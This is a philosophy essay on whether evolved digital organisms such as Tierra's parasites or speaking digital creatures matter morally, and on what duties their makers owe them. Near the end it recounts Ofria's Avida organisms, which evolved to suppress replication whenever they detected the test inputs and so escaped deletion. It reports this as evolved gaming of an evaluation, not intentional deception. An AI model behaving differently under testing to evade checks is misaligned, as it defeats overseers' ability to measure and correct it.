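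Evolved programs fit this account well. In Tierra, a 51-instruction parasite sometimes got past its hosts' resistance. Suppose some feature of its code made this possible and spread for that reason. Then the feature's function is to get past the resistance, in the same sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. Ray did not assign this function, and the feature would have it even if he had never observed the parasite.

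The whole argument, applied to digital organisms, goes like this:

1. A trait's function is the effect for which selection preserved it.
2. Selection preserved many traits of evolved digital organisms because they helped those organisms' ancestors to leave copies.
3. So these traits have functions, and the organisms have ends, such as lasting long enough to reproduce.
4. Whatever helps an organism to reach its ends is good for it and whatever hinders it is bad for it, so the organism has interests.
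5. People have a moral reason to take into account the interests of anything that has them.
6. So people have a moral reason to take into account the interests of evolved digital organisms, even if these feel nothing.

If the argument works, it already applies to existing digital organisms, and Tierra's reaper sets back an organism's interests each time it frees that organism's memory.

#### Knives and other artefacts

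Basl accepts most of this argument but not its conclusion. In a 2019 book that Moosavi discusses, he defends the steps from selection to interests and points out that they also apply to some nonliving things. A designer curves the blade of a chef's knife so that it can rock back and forth. The curve is there because of what it does, so by the same reasoning the knife has ends, and sharpening it is good for it. Other philosophers find this absurd and conclude that an earlier step must be wrong. Basl accepts that knives have interests but rejects step 5, because he thinks interests of this kind do not matter morally, whether they belong to knives or to plants.

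To support this, Basl imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines before she dies. It seems she would do nothing wrong by destroying them. Moosavi replies that this intuition does not favour Basl's view in particular, because the machines might have no interests. The example is also less decisive for evolved programs. If the woman's last machine were running Tierra, some people who would readily destroy a toaster might hesitate to switch it off.

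Biocentrists have tried to exclude artifacts such as knives from the things that matter for their own sake. Gary Varner counts only functions that come from natural selection. Paul Taylor says that a machine's goals derive from its makers' goals, while an organism's goals are its own. Tierra and Avida, described earlier, show how hard these distinctions are to apply. In Tierra nobody rewarded the parasites for anything, so their functions look natural. In Avida the routine for the logic function EQU spread because researchers gave energy to organisms that performed it, so its function looks partly natural, like a heart's, and partly designed, like a calculator's.

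Moosavi reports a good reply to Taylor from Basl and his co-author Ronald Sandler. People bred sheep for human purposes, yet a broken leg is still bad for the sheep. Parents may shape a child's ambitions, but the ambitions still belong to the child. So the energy rewards alone would not show that an Avida organism lacks ends of its own. Varner's test, on the other hand, is too broad. Populations of clay crystals can apparently meet the conditions for natural selection, and hardly anyone thinks that crystals have interests.

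Moosavi's own objection is more damaging, because it applies to evolved organisms without the comparison with knives. A stick floating down a river brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but creating it is not good for the stick. Selection is a more elaborate causal history, but Moosavi argues that a causal history alone cannot make anything good for anyone. A feature may have spread through Tierra because it helped programs leave copies, but it doesn't follow that leaving copies benefits a program.

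#### Whether ancestry matters

Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013), in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, argue that functional status is irrelevant to moral status. They were writing about organisms that scientists might build from scratch, which would have no history of selection, so their functions, and perhaps their interests, would be uncertain. Evolved digital organisms do have such a history, but most of the objections to basing moral status on functional status apply to them as well.

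One objection is that bacteria have evolved functions too, so the argument would give people moral reasons to protect bacteria. Another is that the human brain may have evolved to produce hostility towards outsiders, in which case the argument would give people a moral reason to preserve xenophobia. It would also imply that a brain-dead patient has an interest in staying on life support, even after refusing it in advance, because the machines keep some of the body's functions going.

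Their last example is a "swamp person", who is exactly like an ordinary human being but came together by chance and has no evolutionary past. Nobody would conclude that a friend had no interests after learning that the friend was a swamp person. Similarly, Ray could have typed out the 45-instruction parasite himself. It would have behaved just like the evolved one in the soup, but only the evolved one would have ends that came from selection. It is hard to believe that whether erasing a program harms it depends on the program's ancestry.

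The swamp person shows that a being can have interests without a history of selection, but not that such a history never creates any. A biocentrist can also accept that bacteria matter a little. Xenophobia is harder to explain away, because selection preserves traits that leave copies, even if they make their owners miserable. If selection had made the digital crab permanently anxious, the argument from function would imply that it has an interest in staying anxious. Evolved functions are therefore a poor guide to what is good for an animal that can feel.

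Philosophers disagree about whether having a function counts for or against moral standing. Andrew Brennan, whom Thiel and colleagues discuss, argues that natural things have moral standing partly because they lack an intrinsic function, while human artefacts exist for some purpose.

Douglas and colleagues conclude that an organism's moral standing depends on its mental capacities and other present features, not on its ancestry. That is the better view. It means that the Tierra parasite has no moral claim based on its functions, and that an evolved speaker has the same standing as an identical speaker that someone designed.

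### Being alive, and the alien microbes

Ray counted his programs as alive, and many religious and ecological traditions hold that all life has value. Together, these views would give the parasite moral status whether or not it has interests. But whether software can be alive is contested. Thiel and colleagues cite the theoretical biologist Claus Emmeche, who thinks that life could exist without carbon but not as a computer simulation, because life needs a material basis and a simulation is purely formal. Christopher Langton, who coined the phrase "artificial life", expected to see living things in computers. The dispute matters to anyone who bases moral status on life. According to *Consider the Xenobot*, environmental ethicists disagree about the moral standing of organisms and ecosystems, but almost all deny it to artefacts that are not alive.

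Even if the parasite is alive, few people act as if being alive were enough to make something matter for its own sake. They take antibiotics and pull up weeds without regret. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest that this attitude may be too narrow. If explorers found microbes elsewhere in the solar system, people would not destroy them as casually as they destroy the bacteria that cause pneumonia. This would be partly because the microbes were useful to science, but Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think one could reasonably hold that they also had value of their own. The microbes would not obviously matter less if they turned out to be artificial, left over from an earlier civilisation's technology. So artificial organisms on Earth might have the same kind of value.

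The comparison changes too many things at once. Pneumonia bacteria are common and are killing someone, while the alien microbes are rare and harmless. If an alien microbe infected an astronaut's lungs, doctors would give the astronaut any drug that worked. If the microbes covered a whole planet, few people would object to a biologist sterilising one dish of them, but wiping out the last of them would seem terrible. This suggests the value lies mainly in the kind and its rarity, not in each organism.

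Witkowski and Schwitzgebel leave this possibility open, saying that some artificial life might qualify if what matters is the loss of "a unique, complex, and remarkable thing". On that basis a single Tierra parasite has almost no claim, because the soup contains others like it and Ray's genebank kept copies of successful genotypes on disk. Erasing the only record of an unrepeatable run would be a more serious loss, but more like losing a manuscript than like the death of an animal. The same reasoning is worrying when applied to the speaker. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note that copying might seem to make any one software being less valuable, and they call the idea troubling because people could extend it to humans they regard as replaceable. Rarity cannot be the only thing that counts, because a grieving speaker still grieves even if there is a backup on disk.

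### Social recognition

The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh reject the search for a property within the organism that gives it moral status. As Witkowski and Schwitzgebel describe their view, groups settle moral status by negotiation, and artificial beings might one day take part. The view has some appeal when applied to a creature that can speak, because it could argue, make promises and complain.

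Recognition works badly as a test for creatures that cannot speak. Schwitzgebel warns that such views may be especially vulnerable to superficial features. People respond to cuteness, eyes and movement that seems to have a goal, which may have little to do with consciousness. A maker could display the digital crab as an animal with large eyes or as a row in a table. If recognition decided moral status, changing the graphics could change what the maker owed the crab, even if the crab's life stayed the same.

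Makers can become attached to their creatures too. Steve Grand, lead programmer of the computer game *Creatures*, wrote that his digital animals had "individual little personalities", as Thiel and colleagues report. His affection is understandable, but it is not evidence that the animals felt anything. Recognizing a creature as mattering for its own sake is better understood as a judgment that people can get right or wrong.

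### Beings whose status is unclear

Whether the digital crab matters for its own sake depends mostly on whether it can feel, and there is no agreed test for that. Schwitzgebel expects engineers to build puzzling machines long before people agree on a theory of consciousness. He says a machine has "debatable personhood" if it is reasonable to think it might be a person and also reasonable to think it falls far short of being one.

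Any policy towards a machine that might be a person is risky. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a machine is a person, and keeping it running costs $10 a month. Schwitzgebel compares deleting it to save the money with rolling a die that kills a bystander if it comes up one. But if people give such machines full rights, then in a fire they should save six of them before five human beings, even though the machines may have no more inner life than toasters. Giving each machine 15% of a person's rights doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the machines second-class citizens if they are people, and a large enough group of them would still take priority over human beings if they are not.

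To avoid this problem, Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza proposed the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle in 2015. Under this policy, people should not create AI systems when it is unclear whether those systems would deserve the same moral consideration as human beings. Developers should either make systems that clearly don't deserve it or make something that is clearly a person and treat it as one. Schwitzgebel admits that the policy could block valuable research for a long time, and that companies and governments would probably not follow it. It could also prevent beings who would have had very good lives from existing.

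As worded, the policy does not protect the digital crab, which is nowhere near human status. Schwitzgebel thinks questions about animal-like machines are arguably more urgent, since machines will probably reach that level first. A maker could extend the policy to any being that might be able to suffer.

Evolution makes the policy harder to follow, because an evolving lineage usually changes by small steps, while a designer might, in principle, go straight from a plainly mindless machine to one that everybody accepts as a person. A maker who wants to evolve minds, like the billionaire in Greg Egan's story "Crystal Nights", should expect many generations whose status is unclear, so following the policy strictly would mean not evolving minds at all.

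Makers might also break the policy without realising it. Nobody approves each new organism in an evolutionary run the way a designer has to approve a new machine before building it. A run can last thousands of generations, and a maker who looks only at population statistics could easily miss a change in what the organisms are like. Schwitzgebel lists uncertainty about when machines have crossed the threshold among the reasons the law will probably lag behind.

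This objection shows that a maker cannot apply the policy organism by organism, but the maker can still apply it to the run as a whole by limiting how complex the organisms can become and stopping to examine them. The 2026 system that kept every program to 32 bytes, for example, could not have produced a digital crab. Ignorance would be only a partial excuse for a maker who set no such limits. Basl allows that if rocks had a welfare that nobody could ever discover, people would have no duty to consider it, or would be excused for failing to, but this does not cover a maker who could have checked and chose not to.

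Caution can also go too far, especially with populations this large. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if each of the world's roughly 10 billion billion insects had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, insects would matter far more in total than humanity. Similar sums are easy to produce for software. A single Avida run with 3,600 places and nearly 16,000 generations contains more than 50 million lives. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of mattering as much as a person, the run would carry the moral weight of over 50 people.

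That calculation is weak because no evidence supports its one-in-a-million figure. Birch's test helps because it requires evidence of sentience, not just a possibility that nobody can rule out. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong fairly complain that he never makes clear how much evidence is enough, since he leaves plants off his list even though some scientists defend plant sentience. But nobody has run a trade-off experiment on a Tierra parasite like those run on hermit crabs. A digital crab that passed such experiments should count as a candidate for sentience, and its maker would then have to consider what precautions were reasonable.

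Schwitzgebel and Garza also propose the Emotional Alignment Design Policy, under which designers should make artificial systems that provoke emotional reactions suited to the systems' real moral status. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel endorse the policy and worry about mistakes in both directions. A company might sell a companion that customers love although it feels nothing, or hide a being that deserves rights behind a dull interface so that the company can keep using it.

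The maker of an evolved organism usually controls how it is displayed, even when nobody designed the organism itself. But selection can shape appearances too. If people kept the digital animals they found charming and deleted the rest, charming behaviour would spread whether or not any feeling came with it. The policy also assumes that the designer knows the organism's status. A maker who doesn't know whether the digital crab feels pain cannot give it exactly the right appearance, but can avoid adding a face or a cry that it did not evolve, or reducing it to a number on a chart.

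## Why making a creature could create special duties to it

Suppose a digital world contains a speaker who clearly has a mind and moral status. Everyone then owes the speaker something. A visitor to the laboratory may not torture it, and ought to press a key if that would stop a fault from causing it agony. But the visitor has no duty to keep looking after it. A maker with a special duty would still have to see to the speaker's food, its safety and next month's electricity bill.

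Philosophers have mostly studied these special duties in human parents. Baron (2020), in *A lost cause?*, says any theory of parental obligation must explain why parents owe their children more than the rescue any adult owes a child in danger, why only certain adults owe this extra duty to certain children, and why it is those adults rather than others. A theory of makers' duties must explain the same things about makers. Five accounts, most of them about parents, could be extended to makers.

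### Causing it to exist

On the simplest account, anyone who causes a being with needs to exist must see that those needs are met. *Does egg donation for mitochondrial replacement techniques generate parental responsibilities?* quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who reasoned that a parent causes the child to exist "in a helpless condition" and so would indirectly cause its suffering and death by neglecting it. Another philosopher, J. L. Nelson, whom Baron quotes, compares this with accidentally running over a neighbour with a motorcycle, after which the rider has to put things right whether or not he volunteered to.

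The causal account works best for a father who walks out. He never agreed to raise a child, yet most people think he owes it support. The account works badly for others who helped bring the child about. The child would not exist without the friend who introduced its parents, or the fertility doctor who brought egg and sperm together, but few people think the friend or the doctor must help raise it. Porter's (2014) *Why and How to Prefer a Causal Account of Parenthood* defends the account using a narrower definition of a cause, which according to Baron leaves out matchmakers and midwives, though it still includes the fertility doctor.

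Elizabeth Brake, a critic whom Porter discusses, argues that causing a child to exist does not fully explain why someone owes it a parent's care. If making a needy being is a harm, the maker owes it compensation, which would mean getting the child to independence and a minimally decent life. Parents also owe love and many years of close involvement, which go far beyond that compensation.

Porter replies by distinguishing makers from parents. Everyone who causes a child to exist is a "maker" and must ensure that somebody cares for it. Whoever takes on the role of parent owes the child the rest, and if nobody does, the makers have to step in. In her view, causing someone to exist means making a choice on that person's behalf, and whoever does so must try to make it a good one. She bases the makers' duties on this rather than on compensation.

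Porter calls this account broadly Kantian. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that parents bring a person into the world on their own initiative and without that person's consent, so they must do what they can to make the child "content with his condition". He adds that they may not destroy the child as if it were something they had manufactured, or abandon it to chance.

Nobody can consent to anything before existing, so parents don't override a refusal when they have a child. Kant's remark about consent still matters, because it removes an excuse. A mountain guide can tell a shivering client that she knew about the cold when she signed up, but parents can't say that kind of thing to their child, and a maker can't say it to a creature that can speak and was born into a famine.

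Baron argues that Porter's account fails on either of two readings. If causing a child really creates a weighty duty, the fertility doctor has one too, which is hard to believe. If the duty becomes a parent's duty only when someone accepts the role, then acceptance, rather than causation, makes it parental.

This is a good objection to a theory of parents, but a weaker one to a theory of makers. Baron wants few people to have parental obligations because only a few can raise a child in an intimate relationship. Forty people in a laboratory can't have that kind of relationship with a child, but they can share the work of keeping a server running and a mutation rate low. Baron also suggests in passing that artificial reproduction like that in *Brave New World* might make the question of parental obligation redundant, but it is hard to see why, since people would still be running the process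 that produced the children.

People who disagree about much else support a more modest causal duty. The legal scholar Strauss (2025), in *Parents by Procreation*, argues that someone who helps to create an infant has a special duty to ensure that it receives care. He thinks the duty is too weak to make that person a parent, and that they don't have to raise the child themselves if other willing carers are available. *What Is the Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations* (2026) holds that parents have enforceable duties because they put the child in peril, although libertarians are usually reluctant to say that anyone owes help they never agreed to give.

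### Choosing the role

Brake's own view is voluntarist. She thinks people acquire a parent's duties only by accepting a parent's role, because obligations limit liberty and only choice or wrongdoing can justify limiting it. People can accept the role implicitly, for example by buying baby clothes and taking an infant home.

Adoptive parents are the strongest example for this view, since they did not cause the child to exist but have all the duties of a parent. In another example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man named Bruce stores sperm before a risky medical treatment. A clerical error swaps it with a donor's, and a woman named Bessie uses it to have a child. Many people doubt that Bruce has a father's duties to a child he never meant to have.

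The father who walks out is the obvious counterexample. Brake answers that he still has the same duty of rescue as everyone else, and that biological parents may be particularly well placed to help. But a rich neighbour might be better placed, and nobody would blame the neighbour for the child's poverty as they would blame the father. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the case of a couple who plan to give their baby up for adoption and change their minds fifteen minutes after the birth. On a view that depends on intention, they were not its parents during those fifteen minutes.

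Joseph Millum's theory, which Baron summarises, takes a middle position in which people acquire parental duties through voluntary acts, but social convention decides which acts count. Where men are normally held responsible for the children they father, a man who has sex takes on that responsibility even if he hopes not to have a child. No such convention yet covers people who start evolutionary runs. A scientific society could create one by requiring its members to agree in writing to care for any sentient organism their runs might produce.

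### Handling something hazardous

The philosopher Rivka Weinberg rejects both of these accounts in her book *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2015) and offers the "Hazmat Theory" instead. Sperm and eggs are hazardous, she argues, because they can join and grow into a person with enormous needs. She compares them to explosives and pet lions, according to a 2016 review of the book in Public Discourse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation and Sale of Human Eggs and Sperm* explains that someone who keeps a lion has to pay for the damage it does, however good the fence was. In the same way, people who put their sperm or eggs at high risk of growing into a person must bear the consequences.

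Weinberg's theory works well for a careful couple whose contraception fails. They neither wanted a child nor behaved recklessly, but they are still responsible for it. The theory also gives the right result for a man whose sperm is stolen. According to a review of *The Risk of a Lifetime* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he may be the child's parent but intuitively has no parental responsibility.

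The fertility doctor is a problem for Weinberg's theory too. The doctor has the hazardous material in hand at conception, yet Weinberg holds only the people it came from responsible, which Baron calls arbitrary. *Causal parenthood and the ethics of gamete donation* argues that causal theorists have a promising reply to the complaint that their theory counts too many people as parents, but that this reply also weakens their moral case against sperm and egg donors. It makes a similar point about Weinberg's theory.

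The comparison with a lion is also imperfect, because an escaped lion endangers people who already exist, while a child is both the result of the risk and the person who has to live with it. In *Risk, Responsibility, and Procreative Asymmetries* (2021), Weinberg sets out a general theory in which responsibility for the results of a risk depends on whether imposing the risk was permissible. She finds that this theory does not match people's intuitions about having children. Parents seem to owe a sick child full care even if conceiving it was permissible.

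### Making it vulnerable

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that our special duties to children, friends and clients all arise because they are particularly vulnerable to what we do. In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), Chomanski applies this kind of concern to "sims", conscious minds that exist only as software. He uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable if more people can supply what it needs, if the need is less vital, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse.

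By this measure a sim is about as vulnerable as a being can be. Anders Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, points out that anyone with access to the system could erase a sim, alter its mental states or copy it without its knowledge. Air passengers also depend on other people for their lives, but they choose to, and only for a few hours. A sim could have the mind of an adult and still be as dependent as a baby for as long as it exists.

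If duties to a creature came only from its vulnerability, they would fall on whoever has power over it now. Someone who finds a baby on the doorstep has to do something for it, but whoever left it there has more to answer for. In a digital world, the person with power might be a systems administrator. The administrator would owe the creature something, but it would be absurd if the maker could escape every duty by handing over the password.

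The account must therefore include how the creature became vulnerable. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel argue that people who keep pets, or look after artificial systems that matter for their own sake, have special obligations because they chose to create the vulnerability and dependence.

Creating dependence may not always create a special duty. Suppose a doctor saves a dying stranger with the only available drug, and the drug leaves her needing regular treatment that only he can give. He made her dependent, but he doesn't obviously owe her more than he owes his other patients, because without him she would be dead. A maker can't use this defence, because there was nobody to save before the run began.

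### Controlling its nature

Makers might also decide what their creatures are like. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) point out that someone who builds a mind might be able to set its basic level of happiness. They argue that such a person is directly and substantially responsible for the creature's joy and suffering, and must not choose features that "doom it to pointless misery". In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) holds that creators have some moral reason to choose the being likely to have the best life from among those they could create.

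The clearest case is a designer who could set that level anywhere but leaves it low because that is the software's default. That designer is more responsible for the creature's gloom than anyone else.

But parents who conceive naturally control almost nothing about their child's nature and still owe it a full upbringing. A genetic engineer who edits an embryo for another couple controls much more, but owes the child only careful work. So control seems to create a duty about the features a person controls, not a general duty of care. In Bostrom's list, creators are similarly responsible for their creatures' actions only to the extent that they control what sort of beings they create.

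### A maker who never meets the creatures

A maker might write the first creature's code, set the energy schedule and the mutation rate, start a run on a rented server, and then take a job elsewhere. If the run continues without her, forty thousand generations later the server could be full of creatures that can speak, none of which she has met.

On the causal account, this maker resembles a remote ancestor more than a parent, because every speaker was born to other speakers. We don't expect a great-great-grandmother to answer for descendants born long after her death. Unlike her, though, the maker still controls the world her creatures live in. The speakers' parents can feed and teach them, but they can't change the energy schedule or stop a reaper like the one in Tierra. If Porter is right that those who cause a being to exist must ensure care where nobody else provides it, the maker still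 has a duty concerning whatever the inhabitants can't change for themselves.

On Brake's account, the maker has no special duty, because she never accepted a role. Taking a baby home counts as accepting one, but renting a server does not. She could acquire a duty later if she learned about the speakers and began to look after them. This result is more a reason to doubt voluntarism than to excuse the maker, because it would let people avoid every special duty to a population of minds by deliberately never looking at it.

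Weinberg's theory fits this maker better than it fits most parents. Code that copies itself with errors is a good candidate for hazardous material if it has a real chance of producing minds. She releases it when she starts the run, and she would be responsible for the result even if she took good precautions. Nobody has shown that Tierra's code carries such a risk, so the theory doesn't make Ray responsible for any minds. It also doesn't settle how far evolution's unpredictability might excuse a maker who took the risk.

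If vulnerability alone creates the duty, the duty now falls on the server company and anyone else with access. The maker also has a duty if creating the vulnerability counts, even though she has never met the speakers. Someone who leaves poison in a wood wrongs the walker it kills, even if the walker was born afterwards. Bostrom makes the same point about someone who sets up a mechanism today that will harm a being who comes into existence tomorrow.

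Finally, she controlled some things about the speakers' nature and not others. She chose how often their code would change and whether they would grow old, so she has to answer for those choices. She did not choose their tempers or their talent for music. (With other settings, other speakers would have evolved, so a complaint about the settings also meets the non-identity problem.)

So this maker has a duty on every account except the voluntarist one, though on the account based on control it covers only her settings. None of the accounts requires her to know the speakers individually or to love them. Her duty is closer to that of a water company, which must keep the supply safe for whoever lives in homes it will never visit, including people who move in next year.

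### Parents, pet owners, gods and employers

Writers on artificial minds often explain makers' duties by comparing them with the duties in familiar relationships. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare makers to parents, gods and employers, and Witkowski and Schwitzgebel add pet owners. Both pairs think a maker's duties would not exactly match those in any of these relationships.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think a parent is perhaps the closest model for someone who launches a creature that could not survive without them, and who also shapes it as it grows. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, adds that good parents want their children to live good lives, not just to be useful or compliant, and care about the world their children will inhabit. This concern for the world applies especially well to a maker, who decides what that world is like.

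The comparison with parents is misleading about authority. Parents overrule a small child's wishes because the child can't yet judge for itself, and they stop as it grows up. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that a speaker might have mature judgment from the start. Its maker would then have a parent's responsibilities but would never have had the right to decide what was good for it.

The pet owner is a better model for a maker of digital crabs, which would never be able to manage their own affairs. Owners often had no part in creating the animal, so the comparison also covers someone who takes over an existing run. But it would be disastrous for creatures that can speak, because an owner may sell a dog, neuter it and decide when a vet should end its life.

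Only the comparison with a god captures how much power a maker can have, and it also suits a maker with a very large population of creatures. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe someone running a simulated world who can alter minds, send disasters, raise the dead and return the world to an earlier saved point. They conclude that this person would have a god's obligations, probably including a duty to ensure that the inhabitants don't suffer needlessly.

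But religious traditions disagree about whether gods owe their creatures anything. Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge this and assume that gods do have obligations. They find support in stories such as Mark Twain's "The Chronicle of Young Satan", in which an angel makes tiny living people out of clay, crushes two of them for fighting and carries on talking. Readers' horror at this is some evidence that power of this kind brings duties. It doesn't explain why, so the comparison with gods still needs one of the five accounts to support it.

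Comparing the maker to an employer has the merit of treating the creature as an adult who can refuse. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the comparison could suit an artificial mind that can support itself and willingly enters an arrangement with someone who has adopted it, but they find it too weak in most cases. Workers exist before they take the job and can resign and go home, whereas a speaker has nowhere to go because its maker owns the only world it has ever lived in.

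### Whether a creature's origin can matter

If makers owe more to their own creatures, then a creature's origin affects what somebody owes it. This seems to contradict a principle that Bostrom calls non-discrimination with regard to ontogeny, which holds that how a being came into existence does not affect its moral status. Bostrom also lists a similar principle about the material a being is made of. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept the principle about material, but they say in a footnote that they may not accept the one about origin, depending on how one interprets it, because people have special duties to what they create.

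If two identical speakers evolved in laboratories, one in Oslo and one in Lima, a stranger who could help only one would have no reason to prefer either. The maker in Oslo would have a reason to help the speaker in Oslo, just as a father may save his own child first. As a claim about what strangers owe, the principle is true and is compatible with special duties. But if it means that origin never affects what anyone owes, it is false, even for human children.

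Schwitzgebel and Garza can't separate the two readings so easily, because they think a being's social relationships, including parenthood, can be part of what gives it moral status. Being somebody's creature might therefore itself affect the speaker's status. It is clearer to use "moral status" for what everyone has to recognise and to treat a maker's extra duties separately. Bostrom seems to do this, since the same list includes a responsibility of those who create new beings to provide fairly for them.

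### The debt of existence

A maker might argue that origin counts the other way, and that the creature is the one in debt. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine the owner of a robot with a fully human-like mind. It cost $1,000 to build and costs $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years the owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, the owner calls it ungrateful and says it should be thankful for the time it has had. The owner's argument runs like this:

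1. The robot owes its existence to the owner.
2. The owner would not have built it without being free to stop paying for it.
3. Its life so far has been worth living.
4. So it has nothing to resent if the owner ends its life.

People make a similar case for eating humanely raised beef. The steer has a happy life, and the rancher would never have bred it except for meat. Schwitzgebel and Garza are not sure how well the argument works for animals, but they reject it for the robot. They describe a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son has had eight happy years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather have a boat than keep paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They explain that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen.

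Everything the parents say may be true, but they have still done something monstrous. The mistake is to treat the second premise as a condition that binds the child, when it describes what his parents were willing to do and he never agreed to it. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that having a child is not a decision to make lightly and then undo, and that creating a humanlike mind would be about as serious and irrevocable.

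Anyone who killed the boy would wrong him, so the killing alone doesn't show that his parents had a special duty. The expense of feeding him is better evidence, because Ana and Vijay would do wrong if they refused to pay for food they could afford, while a neighbour who refused would not. Similarly, a stranger can more easily justify refusing to spend $10 a month on the robot than the person who built it can.

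The argument from debt is also self-defeating. The owner can claim the robot's gratitude only because he caused it to exist, and on the causal account that is why he has to look after it. A maker of evolved creatures has an even weaker claim to gratitude, since she didn't set out to create any particular one.

The boy's case is less decisive for a digital crab, which may have no expectations about next year. But the third premise would excuse far more than painless killing. A rancher who burned a happy steer with a cigarette every Sunday could still say that its life was good overall and that it owed its life to him, but he would be wrong to burn it. At most, then, the argument leaves open whether a maker may end an animal's life painlessly. Weinberg mentions a milder version, in which the benefits of life offset its harms and so relieve parents of much of their responsibility. The steer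 example is a problem for that version too, because the animal's good days don't give the rancher permission to hurt it.

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that using legal ownership to justify giving a lower status to a mind equivalent to a human one is about as odious as it was in the case of human slavery. Klotz reports that Joanna Bryson thinks people are obliged not to build machines to which they would have obligations, partly because caring for them would take resources from those who already need help. Her argument against building such machines does not justify neglecting a creature that already exists.

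### Individual virtue and competing institutions

Chomanski thinks that discussions of vulnerability put too much weight on the individual maker's conscience. He writes about whole brain emulations, which would be working software copies of scanned brains, but most of his argument also applies to evolved creatures that speak.

Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man named Balthasar the chance to bring a frozen embryo to life. The child will probably have a decent life, but it will carry an implant through which Balthasar alone can change its moods and intelligence, or kill it. It is permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of selfish people who enjoy cruelty. The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so Chomanski concludes that whether it is permissible to make a vulnerable being depends largely on what people will probably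 do with their power over it.

Most people are neither saints nor sadists, so he looks for institutions that would give them an incentive to treat sims well. He doubts most existing models. Interest groups could capture a licensing system for makers. Several studies of child protection found that compulsory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Research ethics boards also have critics, and other researchers say there are no workable criteria for judging how well the boards perform. Each of these models gives power to one authority, whose staff are no more virtuous than the makers they supervise.

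Chomanski therefore prefers competition. Sims who could earn money would pay agencies to protect them and switch agencies if the service was bad. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated sims, because each would be a possible customer. Alternatively, sims could choose their citizenship, and countries would compete for their taxes.

He is right that a duty gives little protection if the only person enforcing it is the person who owes it. But his comparison is lopsided, because he judges child protection and ethics boards by their records, which are poor or unclear, while agencies that sell protection to sims have no record to judge.

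A more serious objection is that the maker controls everything a sim would need to become a customer. The sim would have to know that agencies exist, be able to contact them, earn money they accept and have somewhere else to run. Speakers who evolved on an unattended server might not know there is a world outside it. A law could force makers to open their worlds, but that would bring back the central authority that Chomanski distrusts. Without such a law, the market would depend on makers opening their worlds voluntarily, and so on the individual virtue it was meant to replace.

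Chomanski concedes that his market would probably not work for animal-like sims, which can't sign contracts. For them, he suggests letting other people sue abusive makers and keep part of the damages. He notes that this would give the people who sue a financial interest in abuse, and hopes that insurers might limit it. The people suing would also have to find the victims. Chomanski suggests that agencies might detect secret laboratories by their energy use, but they couldn't tell from that whether anything on the server was in pain.

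## Whether unpredictable evolution reduces the maker's responsibility

Suppose a digital crab evolves that can feel pain, and its life is mostly painful. Its maker might say this is not her doing. She wrote the rules and started the run, but mutation and selection produced the crab, and she had no idea anything like it would appear. She might say the same if the crab's descendants escaped and damaged a hospital's computers.

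The maker of an evolved creature claims that she lacked both knowledge and control. Someone who designs a robot to be frightened can't use this excuse, because she chose the fear. Philosophers usually require both knowledge and control for responsibility. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) describes the standard view that agents are responsible for an action if they are aware of its relevant consequences and in control of performing it.

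### How far evolution surprises its makers

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for stories about evolving programs that had done something unexpected. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes.

One came from Charles Ofria, a member of the group behind the 2003 Avida experiment. He wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without letting them get faster at copying themselves. His system paused at every mutation, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied. If it copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. Ofria eventually found that he had been using the same inputs in every test. Organisms had evolved that stopped copying whenever they received those inputs, so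 they avoided deletion and copied quickly outside the test.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up, so one that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues compare the original behaviour to playing dead, but it didn't require any intention to deceive, because the test had deleted the organisms that copied quickly in it and left the others.

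In another experiment, small wheeled robots earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison, and each had a blue light it could switch on. When the robots were competing, the researchers expected them to keep their lights off near food. Some switched their lights on anyway, but drove behind the food, where their rivals couldn't see them. Thomas Ray had expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but it produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing.

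Lehman and colleagues picked these stories because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such surprises happen. But we also have a theoretical reason to expect them. For many programs, nobody can work out the result without running them, even though every step follows fixed rules. The maker is therefore right that she often couldn't have predicted a particular trait.

### What the maker could have known

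Although Ofria could not have predicted that his organisms would play dead, he could have predicted that selection would favour any organism that passed the test and copied itself quickly afterwards. Similarly, a man who throws bricks off a roof into a crowded street doesn't know whom he will hit, but he knows enough to be responsible for the injury.

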